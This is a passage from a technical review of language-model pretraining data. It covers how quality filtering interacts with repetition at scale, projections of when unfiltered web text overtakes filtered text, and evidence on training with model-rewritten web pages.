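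Their scaling law gives each quality group its own usefulness and lets that usefulness decay. The error after n examples is

y = a·n^b + d,

where b is negative, and a more negative b means the error falls faster. Each repeat shrinks b, so that after k repeats it has become

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. In their fits, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. With a τ of 5, four repeats would bring the best group down to about −0.10, level with fresh examples from the worse group. This is close to what they measured. The law predicted that developers should keep the top 10% for budgets up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

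The numbers may not apply to language models. Image-caption models learn by comparing every pair with many others, so as the pool grows, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of examples. Goyal and colleagues say this could delay the reversal in larger pools.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found, however, that strictly filtered text can be better for training even when it has to be repeated. They compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, a subset about a tenth of the size selected by a classifier. With the same total number of training tokens, ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch on RefinedWeb across a wide range of compute budgets.

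The result depended on weight decay. Fang and colleagues' largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. After ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline text, its Core score was 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. One epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text gave 55.0, so repetition lowered the score by almost three points even with doubled weight decay. They expected the comparison to reverse when text became much scarcer than compute, but did not test that case.

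### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues did test it. They took random samples, which they call pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text that Li and colleagues had released. This "unfiltered" data is still text extracted from web pages, not the whole pages.

On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Share of the pool it keeps |
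|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition within a page | 45.3% |
| English-language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline filter | 2.1% |

They trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, varied the length of training and looked for the lowest loss achievable with each dataset, regardless of compute. They averaged the loss over three collections of held-out text: ordinary web pages, educational pages and model-written articles.

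For the smallest model, the raw pool was still worse than the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens and showed no sign of catching up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw pool overtook all five filters after enough training, and sooner for bigger models. The lowest loss came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool.

The full DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, which is very little for a large model. So Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and training on the raw pool still gave better results.

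They then used larger pools to see how the crossing point moved. They define it as the shortest training on the raw pool that beats the best result the same model can reach with any amount of training on RefinedWeb text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the crossing came after about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool (roughly 0.7 billion tokens), three epochs of a 2-billion-token pool (roughly 6 billion) and ten epochs of the 10-billion-token pool (roughly 100 billion). A pool 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Bigger models crossed sooner, while a model with 80 million parameters crossed in the smallest pool but apparently never in the largest.

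Adding raw web pages helps, which is surprising because they contain a lot of spam and broken text. To test how well models tolerate such text, Mohri and colleagues deliberately added junk to the smallest pool. One kind of junk was random strings of words from a set of 10,000 meaningless words they had invented. These strings hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew.

The other kind came from additional web pages with the words of each page in random order. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters was better with this text than without it, unless the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. Even the model trained on that mixture was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "Paris" and "France" are related. The shuffled text did make the models worse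 at predicting the first word of a document, where they could not yet tell whether the text was shuffled.

### Why junk might stop mattering

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of why size matters. They consider a linear model that has to learn several separate tasks, some useful and some not. Its rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can hold. If the tasks contain k such patterns, the lowest error the model can reach is

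noise + σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_k,

where σ² is the error from leaving a pattern out, and the patterns run from the most costly to the least. If r is at least k, the model leaves nothing out and the junk does no harm. If r is smaller, a common junk pattern can take the place of a rare useful one. Real language models are much more complicated, but this would explain why the raw pool never won with the smallest model.

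False text is a different problem from meaningless text. A model that repeatedly reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it, whatever the model's size. In another simple model, a share p of the relevant training examples supports the right answer to a question. A filter keeps a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the examples that support wrong answers. It then lowers the loss on the right answer by

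−ln[p + (1 − p) × f/t].

If half the examples are correct and the filter is twice as likely to keep a correct example as an incorrect one, the gain is 0.29. If 92% are correct, even a perfect filter gains only 0.08. A very strict filter can make things worse if it removes nearly everything on the subject and leaves t smaller than f.

Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check which case is closer to the real web. For exam questions on medical genetics, they found an average of 2.8 pages supporting the right answer and 0.23 contradicting it, which gives the 92% above. The other three subjects had even smaller shares of contradicting pages. This was a brief check of textbook subjects, and the share of false pages could be much higher on contested topics or recent events.

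### How far away 10^30 FLOPs is

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from the crossing points to estimate how much compute the whole 240-trillion-token pool would need to beat RefinedWeb. They made one estimate assuming 600 tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs. Both are about 10^30 FLOPs, 2,000 times the figure they use for the current frontier.

Kim and colleagues cite growth in pretraining compute of 4-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes 5.5 years, so the crossing would come in 2031 or 2032. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOPs by 2030. The remaining tenfold increase would take another 1.7 years at 4-fold annual growth. The full 2,000-fold increase would take about 7 years if compute tripled each year and 11 years if it doubled.

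The growth of the web would hardly delay the point at which filtering stops helping. Judging from the crossing points, the compute needed to reach it seems to rise with roughly the square of the pool's size. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, which would make the pool about 20% larger after six years and raise the required compute by about 40%. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, that is a delay of about three months. The same relationship implies that with a pool a hundred times smaller, filtering would stop helping at around 10^26 FLOPs, which frontier runs have already passed. Filtering might therefore stop helping first in languages or subjects with little text, although developers normally train on those together with other material, which could change the result.

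The estimate is fragile. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach its crossing point in the largest pool, so the projection to 10^30 FLOPs extrapolates by a factor of more than a billion. Some of the crossing points behind the estimate are also projections, from loss curves that had not yet crossed. The agreement between the two methods gives only limited reassurance, because they describe very different training runs. At 10^30 FLOPs, training for four epochs implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while training on 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs. In the experiments, loss sometimes rose again at very high epoch counts. If that starts earlier in huge models, the 42-epoch run might never reach the crossing point.

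The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, which removes 87% of the pool. A looser filter could stay useful for longer. Much of what an English-language filter discards is presumably good text in other languages, so the raw pool's advantage may not come mainly from junk. Jha and colleagues found that one pass through raw web text beat 32 passes through strictly filtered text, but they thought a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

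### What could move the crossing point

Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models and warned that mixtures of experts might need more careful data selection. Results from Jha and colleagues suggest that the crossing could come sooner for those models, because repetition harms them more and a strict filter forces more repetition. Jha and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, removed much of the harm. With strong enough dropout, mixtures of experts beat dense models even after 64 repeats, though no method made repeated text as good as fresh text.

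Better handling of repeats would help filtered text most, since it has to be repeated more. Mohri and colleagues tried weight decay values between 0.1 and 0.5, while Kim and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 3.2 worked best for models of similar size. The effective gap is smaller, because Mohri and colleagues mostly used higher learning rates, which strengthen the effect of weight decay. Even so, the filtered datasets might have done somewhat better with stronger settings, and the point where unfiltered text overtakes them would then come later.

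Using loss as the measure may matter more. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees by a quality classifier. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on school science questions, but it did not reliably lower their loss on the high-quality examples that the filtering was meant to match. For two of the sets of examples, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

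The explanation is in how the classifier ranks pages. It favours a page x when the ratio

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

is high, where p_good is the page's probability among the good examples and p_web is its probability among ordinary web pages. A page can therefore rank highly because it looks unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't typical of the good examples. The pages this selects happen to be close to benchmark questions. In one test, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to build a large "high-quality" set and then filtered again with that set as the model to imitate. Training on the new selection gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for training on the high-quality set itself.

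A filter could therefore keep its advantage on benchmarks after it no longer improves loss. Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks as for loss, but the scores were noisy. Nait Saada and colleagues avoided repeating any text, so their experiments don't show whether the benchmark gain lasts when text is repeated. Part of it may last, since in experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues on mixing proportions, gains from matching the training data to the test did not fade as training got longer.

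Mohri and colleagues did not compare any datasets containing synthetic text, which is made by rewriting good pages or generating new ones. Synthetic text could let developers keep a strict filter without repeating the same words so often. Mohri and colleagues think this would probably just raise the compute needed for the crossing, as long as the discarded pages contain useful information. If those pages help mainly by making memorization harder, synthetic text might replace them completely.

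Developers can also use the quality score to decide how often each page appears in training, rather than only whether to keep it. Fang and colleagues tried this by drawing 138 billion training tokens from a pool about twice that size. Repeating the best documents up to five times, and weaker ones less, gave a Core score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for keeping documents above a cut-off. The gain is small, but it suggests that quality scores could stay useful even when discarding low-scoring pages no longer helps.

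### A multiplier that falls towards 1

A strict filter can have a large compute multiplier over raw text when the target score is easy to reach. Harder scores require the model to repeat the filtered text more, which shrinks the multiplier until it equals 1 at the crossing point. Beyond that, a developer who kept the strict filter would do worse than one who used no filter. A sensible developer would loosen the filter along the way, as Goyal and colleagues recommend, so the multiplier of the best available filter would fall towards 1 but not below it.

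If the multiplier from filtering shrinks as compute grows, effective compute grows more slowly than actual compute, whereas the two grow equally fast if developers have merely used up the gain. For example, if the multiplier fell from 8 to 1 while compute grew 2,000-fold, at a rate of 4-fold a year, effective compute would grow only about 2.7-fold a year. Models would still improve, but some of each year's extra compute would go towards replacing an advantage that filtering used to provide.

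Repetition is not the only reason a multiplier can change with scale. When a model is large enough for its size to hardly matter, a common scaling law gives its loss as

L = E + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. If filtering changes only B, raw text needs the same multiple of tokens at every loss, namely (B_raw/B_filtered)^(1/β). If filtering also changes β, the multiple grows or shrinks as training gets longer. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text and found that changes to the data alter both. Some treatments that looked best at a small scale fell behind at a larger one.

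Whether the factor rises or falls at frontier scale depends on the baseline. Patel and Han's factor of 12 over OpenWebText comes from runs too short to need any repetition. A frontier run would have to repeat that small corpus thousands of times, and almost any large web corpus would beat it by far more than a factor of 12. The fall towards 1 applies to the comparison with the whole raw archive, which measures the effect of filtering itself.

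## Having a model rewrite web pages

A developer who runs short of good web pages can have a model reword the ones they have. The model that produces this synthetic text, called the rewriter, is usually an existing model trained for other purposes, and it can be quite small.

### From a messy page to a clean one

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) published the method that much later work builds on. They had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite pages from C4 in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, text like Wikipedia, terse and difficult text, and questions with answers. They kept each passage to 300 tokens or fewer because the model often lost information from longer ones.

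Here is an invented page as a web crawler might have saved it:

> HOME | SHOP | CONTACT ME so loads of people ask why there kettle goes white inside!! its limescale, you get it with hard water. i just put in half vinegar half water, leave it an hour then rinse it LOADS. boil it once after or your tea will taste of chips lol. 12 comments. You may also like: best toasters

And here is what a rewriter might return if the developer asks for the style of an encyclopedia:

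Limescale is a white deposit that forms inside kettles in areas with hard water. A mixture of equal parts vinegar and water removes it in about an hour. Rinsing the kettle thoroughly and boiling fresh water in it once gets rid of the vinegar taste.

A question-and-answer version of the page might begin with the question of why a kettle turns white inside. A tutorial version would list the cleaning steps in order. Both versions keep the facts and drop the menu, the joke and the spelling mistakes. If the model added that limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, that fact would come from its training, not from the page.

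Researchers often check the rewrites only lightly. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) removed bad rewrites with a few simple rules. The last step is to mix the rewrites with natural text. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts of each, partly so that the trained model could still handle typos and clumsy writing.

### The reported speed-ups

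Maini and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and reported that training on C4 plus rewrites of it took about a third of the compute to match the results of training on C4 alone. Adding more web text did not have the same effect. On eight tests of general understanding, a model trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4%, and one trained on all of it averaged 47.3%. A model trained on half of C4 and the rewrites of that half averaged 49.4%.

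NVIDIA then applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). As *FineInstructions* (2026) describes the method, NVIDIA first filtered Common Crawl for high-quality documents, then had a model rephrase them, write questions and answers about them, and condense or list the knowledge in them. The project rephrased about 2 trillion tokens, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

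*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) makes the largest claims, for a method called BeyondWeb. DatologyAI sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Pratyush Maini, first author of the 2024 paper, was one of the two core researchers. BeyondWeb rewrites good web pages in many styles and formats. DatologyAI compared it with the two earlier methods by training models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. The baseline was RedPajama, a web corpus with little filtering. For each of the earlier methods, rewrites made up 40% of the training text and RedPajama the rest.

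| Training text | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 56.6% |
| With question-and-answer rewrites, as in the 2024 recipe | 58.4% |
| With rewrites from Nemotron-CC | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after training on 23.2 billion tokens, and the Nemotron-CC model's after 66.2 billion. These are compute multipliers of 7.7 and 2.7, not counting the compute used for rewriting.

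The three methods improved accuracy by 1.8, 2.7 and 2.6 points in turn. This looks like a recurring gain, or at least a run of one-off gains that had not started to shrink. But the question-and-answer rewrites started from ordinary RedPajama pages, whereas Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb started from pages selected by a filter. Some of the later progress, and some of the 7.7, is therefore the familiar gain from filtering.

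A smaller experiment by DatologyAI separates the two effects better. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of selected pages. Training on these pages twice gave an average score of 45.5%. Training on them once, plus an equal amount of rewritten text, gave 49.2%, and the full BeyondWeb method gave 50.4%. Rewriting improved results beyond good filtering alone, and most of the gain did not depend on the company's full method.

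Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, provide a check from outside DatologyAI, although they did not test the BeyondWeb corpus. Their open corpus, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens of rewritten FineWeb pages. They used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to turn pages into maths problems, lists of common questions, tables and tutorials. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites. Training with tables, the best format, gave an average score of 17.2 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for training on DCLM text alone. DCLM was the strongest of the filtered corpora they tried, so this is better evidence for rewriting than a gain over raw web pages would be. However, the difference in scores does not show what the compute multiplier would be.

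Rewriting can also bring discarded pages back into use. Niklaus and colleagues took pages that a classifier had rated low in educational value and rewrote them as tutorials. Models trained on an equal mixture of these tutorials and high-quality pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for high-quality pages alone. Tutorials made from high-quality pages scored higher still, at 14.3.

All of this took little compute. The whole FinePhrase corpus took about 14,700 hours of processor time, while an earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours.

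### How much of the mixture can be rewrites

In the largest study of mixtures of natural and model-written text, Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on unfiltered Common Crawl text, rewrites of it, and textbook-style articles that a model wrote from scratch. They measured loss on a varied collection of English text. With enough training data, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone.

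Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on natural text, and Kang and colleagues' scaling laws predict that it would do worse in models larger than the ones tested. The best share of rewrites seemed to settle near 30%. That figure is approximate because they tested 20% and 50% in their detailed search but nothing in between, and tested 33% only in a separate set of runs.

A firm limit of 30% on the share of training tokens that can be rewrites would greatly restrict how much rewriting could ease the shortage of text. A frontier training run needs roughly 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. If 30% of these were rewrites, the developer would need nearly 29 trillion tokens of natural text, which is seven or eight passes through DCLM-Baseline. With 70% rewrites, about three passes would be enough, but the rewriter would have to produce seven or eight versions of every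 page.

The limit is probably not that firm. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% rewrites, and every share from 10% to 90% beat the filtered web text. Their findings probably differ from those of Kang and colleagues partly because they used benchmarks and Kang and colleagues used loss. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the FinePhrase rewrites. Its fitted formula puts the best share at no more than 32% for predicting general web text and 77% for answering questions, but up to 100% for maths and code.

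The studies also disagree about how the best share of rewritten text changes as models grow. Kang and colleagues found that for question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% to 30% in larger models. Roberts and colleagues found that it rises with compute, partly because they count the compute used for rewriting, which matters less when the model in training is large. Ardalani and colleagues also found that mixtures of original and rewritten text beat either alone and that the best ratio changes with compute. A developer therefore could not safely copy the ratio from a small experiment into a frontier run.

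### A forecast for synthetic maths

The total amount of useful synthetic text may also have a ceiling. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that gains from its synthetic maths data will diminish after about 300 billion tokens. The largest dataset it tested was 4.5 billion tokens, almost 70 times smaller.

Their data was also quite different from rewritten web pages. They selected about 520,000 web documents on mathematics, had one model write questions based on them and had a second model, specialized in maths, write the answers. They used the results to give further training to models that had already finished pretraining, and measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

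error = B / (D₀ + D^β) + E,

where D is the number of synthetic tokens, D₀ stands for what the model had already learned about the subject, and E is the error that no amount of this data would remove. Because of E, the fitted curve has to level off somewhere.

| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
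| 300 billion (forecast) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (forecast) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (forecast) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

By 1 trillion tokens, the forecast shows the smaller model beating the larger one. That is unlikely, which suggests the formula is unreliable so far beyond the data. The forecast gives little reason to expect web rewriting to stop helping at 300 billion tokens.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence on whether developers can keep reusing the same pages. Qin and colleagues used several methods to make up to 300,000 questions from only 2,000 documents. Rephrasing the questions already in the documents soon stopped improving the trained model, while combining concepts from the documents into new questions was still improving it at 150 questions per document. Restating a fixed set of material therefore seems to stop helping much sooner than building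 new problems from it. The documents weren't the only source of material, however, because a strong maths model answered every new question.

### Three explanations

Whether rewriting can keep producing gains depends on why it helps. One explanation is that the rewriter adds some of its own knowledge to the text, such as the detail about calcium carbonate in the kettle example. This would be a mild form of distillation, so the gain would recur each time a better rewriter became available, but it would mostly help weaker models catch up.

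Another explanation is that a model learns a fact better when its training data states the fact in several ways. If so, developers could keep improving models for a while by adding new versions of each page, even without a better rewriter. But each page contains a limited number of facts, and the tenth explanation of limescale probably teaches the model less than the second. The gain would therefore be one-off, though perhaps large, and developers could extend it by finding new kinds of rewriting.

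Rewriting may also raise scores by making web pages look more like the tests. Most benchmarks consist of questions, unlike most web pages. Maini and colleagues gave the closer match in format as one reason for their results, along with the better quality of the rewritten text. The gain from format would end once the two matched, at least until developers adopted a different kind of test.

### What a larger rewriter adds

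If the rewriter's knowledge were the main source of the gain, larger rewriters should produce better training text. Several teams have tested this by changing only the rewriter. The table shows average benchmark scores from two of them. Niklaus and colleagues used Gemma 3 models to write maths problems, and DatologyAI used Llama models. Their scores are on different scales.

| Rewriter's parameters | Niklaus and colleagues, training a 1.2-billion-parameter model | Niklaus and colleagues, training a 6.2-billion-parameter model | DatologyAI, training a 1-billion-parameter model |
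|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 | |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 | 47.3 |
| 3 billion | | | 48.8 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 | |
| 8 billion | | | 49.2 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 | |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 | |

Very small models rewrite web pages badly, but making the model larger soon stops helping, at about 1 billion parameters in one study and somewhere above 3 billion in the other. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured loss. Rewrites by a model with 8 billion parameters were better than those by one with 3 billion. Compared with the 8-billion model, a model with 70 billion did no better on questions and answers and worse on encyclopedia-style text.

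A rewriter's general ability did not predict the quality of its training text either. DatologyAI compared four rewriters from different developers, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training text. The results for all four were within a percentage point of each other, however. Among the six small rewriters that Niklaus and colleagues compared, two from 2025 (Qwen 3 and Gemma 3) did slightly worse than two from 2024 (Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.1). Rewriting the same pages with a newer model is one of the more direct tests of whether data gains recur, and in these experiments a newer model did not reliably help.

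The rewriter's knowledge may still contribute to the gain in these experiments. According to Roberts and colleagues, SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as the models that Niklaus and colleagues trained on its rewrites. Even a small rewriter's text could therefore contain much that those models had not learned. But the gain would recur only if stronger rewriters kept producing better text, and on these tests they mostly did not.

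Two results suggest that larger rewriters might produce better training data on harder material. When Niklaus and colleagues used a prompt that asks the rewriter to reason about a page and plan before rewriting it, a rewriter with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6 and one with 1 billion scored 13.7. For maths and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%. Roberts and colleagues suggest that these rewrites passed on good maths and code from SmolLM2's own training, which the web pages lacked. Most of the experiments on rewriter size used fairly easy benchmarks and small models trained for a short time, so they could easily miss an advantage that appears only when a frontier model rewrites material on difficult subjects.

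### Variety and test format

A small rewriter can restate a fact or turn a page into questions, so the results on rewriter size fit the other two explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires other evidence.

The best evidence that variety helps comes from Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of rewriters. They asked SmolLM2 and Qwen 3 to turn pages into maths problems with worked solutions, and looked at 1,000 outputs from each. Every output from Qwen 3 had both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet the models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Niklaus and colleagues think that Qwen 3's text was too uniform. In a sample of 10,000, more than three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, so variety may not be the whole reason.

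DatologyAI's longer training runs support the same conclusion. Question-and-answer rewrites gave an early advantage that stopped growing, while the lead from BeyondWeb's more varied text kept growing. In the longest run, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, BeyondWeb was still extending its lead over RedPajama when the other synthetic corpora's leads had begun to shrink.

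Variety alone might not explain the size of the gain. In DatologyAI's small experiment, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of fresh natural text scored 46.2%, three points lower than one trained on half as much natural text plus rewrites. If rewriting helped only by avoiding repeated pages, it should not beat entirely new pages. It could if stating one fact in two ways teaches a model more than stating two facts once each. DatologyAI cites an earlier experiment with author biographies in which rewriting improved what a model learned.

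The match with test formats explains at least part of the benchmark gains. Of the five Nemotron-CC prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested separately, only the one that produces questions and answers beat DCLM. Their own table format, which also includes a question, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by nearly 19 points. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that asks how a passage continues, from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn against confusing better training text with text that happens to resemble a benchmark. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because the rewrites overlapped with the tests slightly less often than the original pages did.

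To estimate the effect of format without rewriting, DatologyAI changed the share of natural web text that is conversational, such as question forums and customer support pages. Raising this share from about 4% to 20% improved accuracy from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it further to 50% added only 0.1 points. Rewriting adds several points, so matching the tests' format in this way can account for only a small part of the gain, though imitating the tests more closely might do more.

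The lower loss on ordinary text is also hard to explain by the format of the test. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies in the training and test text. Raw Common Crawl matched the test text most closely, but the mixtures with rewrites reached a lower loss. Word frequencies are a crude measure of similarity, but they don't support the idea that the rewrites helped by resembling the test text.

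Variety therefore looks like the best supported of the three explanations. Test format also seems to add to the benchmark scores, and the rewriter's knowledge seems to matter most in maths and code. If that is right, the next gain is more likely to come from a new kind of rewriting than from a better rewriter. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests with the same small rewriter, changing the prompt raised the score from 11.8 to 15.3, while replacing that rewriter with one 27 times larger slightly lowered it. New prompts are easy to try, but nobody knows how many more will be as useful as the first few.

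## Models trained on their own rewrites

The rewriters in most of these experiments had been trained on far more text than the models that learned from them. A frontier developer has no stronger model to use, so rewriting can keep raising the highest level of ability only if a model can improve by training on text rewritten by a model no better than itself. Roberts and colleagues tested this most thoroughly in an October 2026 study. They tried both a well-trained outside rewriter and rewriters trained on almost nothing except the text available to the model being trained, and they counted the compute used for rewriting.

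### What a rewritten token costs

Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, and a rewriter has to read the old page and then write the new one. If both are the same length, each rewritten token costs 4 FLOPs per parameter of the rewriter. The total compute is then

C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D,

where N and D are the parameters and tokens of the model in training, as before, N_r is the number of parameters of the rewriter, and R is the share of the tokens that are rewrites. Dividing the second term by the first shows that rewriting adds a fraction (2/3) × R × N_r/N to the cost of training.

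The largest models in the study have 22 billion parameters. If a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produces 32% of the training tokens, rewriting adds 2/3 × 0.32 × 1.7/22, or under 2%, to the training compute. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and every token is a rewrite, it adds 67%.

The rule leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. That makes sense for someone who downloads a free model, but SmolLM2, the outside rewriter, took about 11 times as much compute to train as the largest models in the study. On the other hand, the rule counts all the rewriting compute toward one training run, and a developer could use the same rewrites in many runs.

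### Predicting the best share of rewrites

Roberts and colleagues predict a model's loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F.

The first two terms are standard. They shrink as the model gets larger and reads more tokens. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, and it depends on the share of rewrites. F is a penalty for repeating natural text. If the natural corpus has T tokens, the model passes through it (1 − R)D/T times, and the penalty is

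F = P × (1 − R)^s × [(1 − R)D/T − 1].

P and s are fitted constants. The penalty is zero if the model makes no more than one pass, and the factor (1 − R)^s reduces the harm from each extra pass when rewrites are mixed in.

The formula for E(R) is

E(R) = E₀ − λ₁ ln[1 − (1 − ρ₁)R] − λ₂ ln[ρ₂ + (1 − ρ₂)R].

Here λ₁ reflects how much of the test text is text that natural pages cover better than rewrites, and ρ₁ is how common such text is among the rewrites, relative to natural pages. λ₂ and ρ₂ do the same for test text that the rewrites cover better. The λ₁ term is therefore the harm from removing natural text, and the λ₂ term is the benefit of adding rewrites.

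The study measures loss in bits per byte, which divides the loss by the number of bytes in the text (about one per English letter) so that models with different tokens can be compared. The main test, Paloma, averages 16 collections that include web pages, Wikipedia, social media and code. With the values fitted for FineWeb-Edu, making rewrites a third of the training text raises the loss by 0.009 bits per byte because there is less natural text, but the rewrites lower it by 0.092, a net improvement of about 0.08. A small share of rewrites gives most of this improvement, since the same curve gives 0.076 with only 10% rewrites.

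In the setting with an outside rewriter, natural text was plentiful and no model trained on the same page twice. Roberts and colleagues trained about 600 models on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu and SmolLM2's rewrites of it. By their formula, the best share of rewrites was under 10% for a budget of 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and 32% for 10^22. To check this, they trained four models with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget, which was 33 times the largest used to fit the formula.

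| Model | Paloma loss | Maths loss | Code loss | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| The rewriter itself | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The model with 32% rewrites had the lowest Paloma loss of the four, within 1.1% of the forecast, which is a good result for the formula. The rising share doesn't mean that larger models learn more from rewrites, however. If rewriting were free, the formula would put the best share at about 33% for every budget.

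### Did the model beat its rewriter?

The model whose training data was 32% rewrites predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 Paloma collections, using about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Rewrites can therefore help a model surpass the one that wrote them.

That result is weaker evidence for learning without a stronger teacher than it sounds. The 22-billion-parameter model is 13 times the size of its rewriter, and the version trained without rewrites also beat the rewriter on 6 collections. The rewriter is a version of SmolLM2 trained to follow instructions, which made it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The 22-billion-parameter model beats the original SmolLM2 on only 3 collections.

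The gains were also concentrated in text that FineWeb-Edu covers badly. Code accounts for a third of the average improvement from adding rewrites, and the five social media collections account for another 43%. Eight collections of web pages, encyclopedia articles, newspaper text and academic papers together account for only 4%. The improvement on code probably came from SmolLM2's own training. The improvement on social media is harder to explain, because the rewriter produced tutorials, tables, maths problems and lists of questions.

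By extrapolation, a model trained on natural text alone at 10^22 FLOPs would need about 5 times as many tokens to match one trained on the mixture. A second fit, which includes more of the runs, gives a factor of 12, with an error range from 6 to 45. Both fits imply that the factor grows with compute until no amount of FineWeb-Edu is enough. But a developer could probably close much of the gap by adding real code to the corpus.

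Rewriting also helps less when the original corpus is better. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM text, the best share of rewritten text fell to about 8%, and the estimated improvement fell from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte.

### Five billion tokens and a home-made rewriter

The second setting is closer to the problem frontier developers face. Roberts and colleagues fixed a seed of 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and trained a rewriter on one pass through it. The rewriter then produced many versions of the seed pages, and they trained a new model, the same size as the rewriter, on a mixture of the seed and the rewrites. They repeated this for models with 550 million, 837 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

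The compute budgets, which included the compute used for rewriting, ranged from the equivalent of 3 to 24 training passes through the 5-billion-token seed. At the largest budget, a model without rewrites was trained on 120 billion tokens, all from repeated passes through the seed. Because rewriting used part of the budget, a model whose training data was 71% rewrites was trained on only 81 billion tokens, from about five passes through the seed and a dozen new versions of each page.

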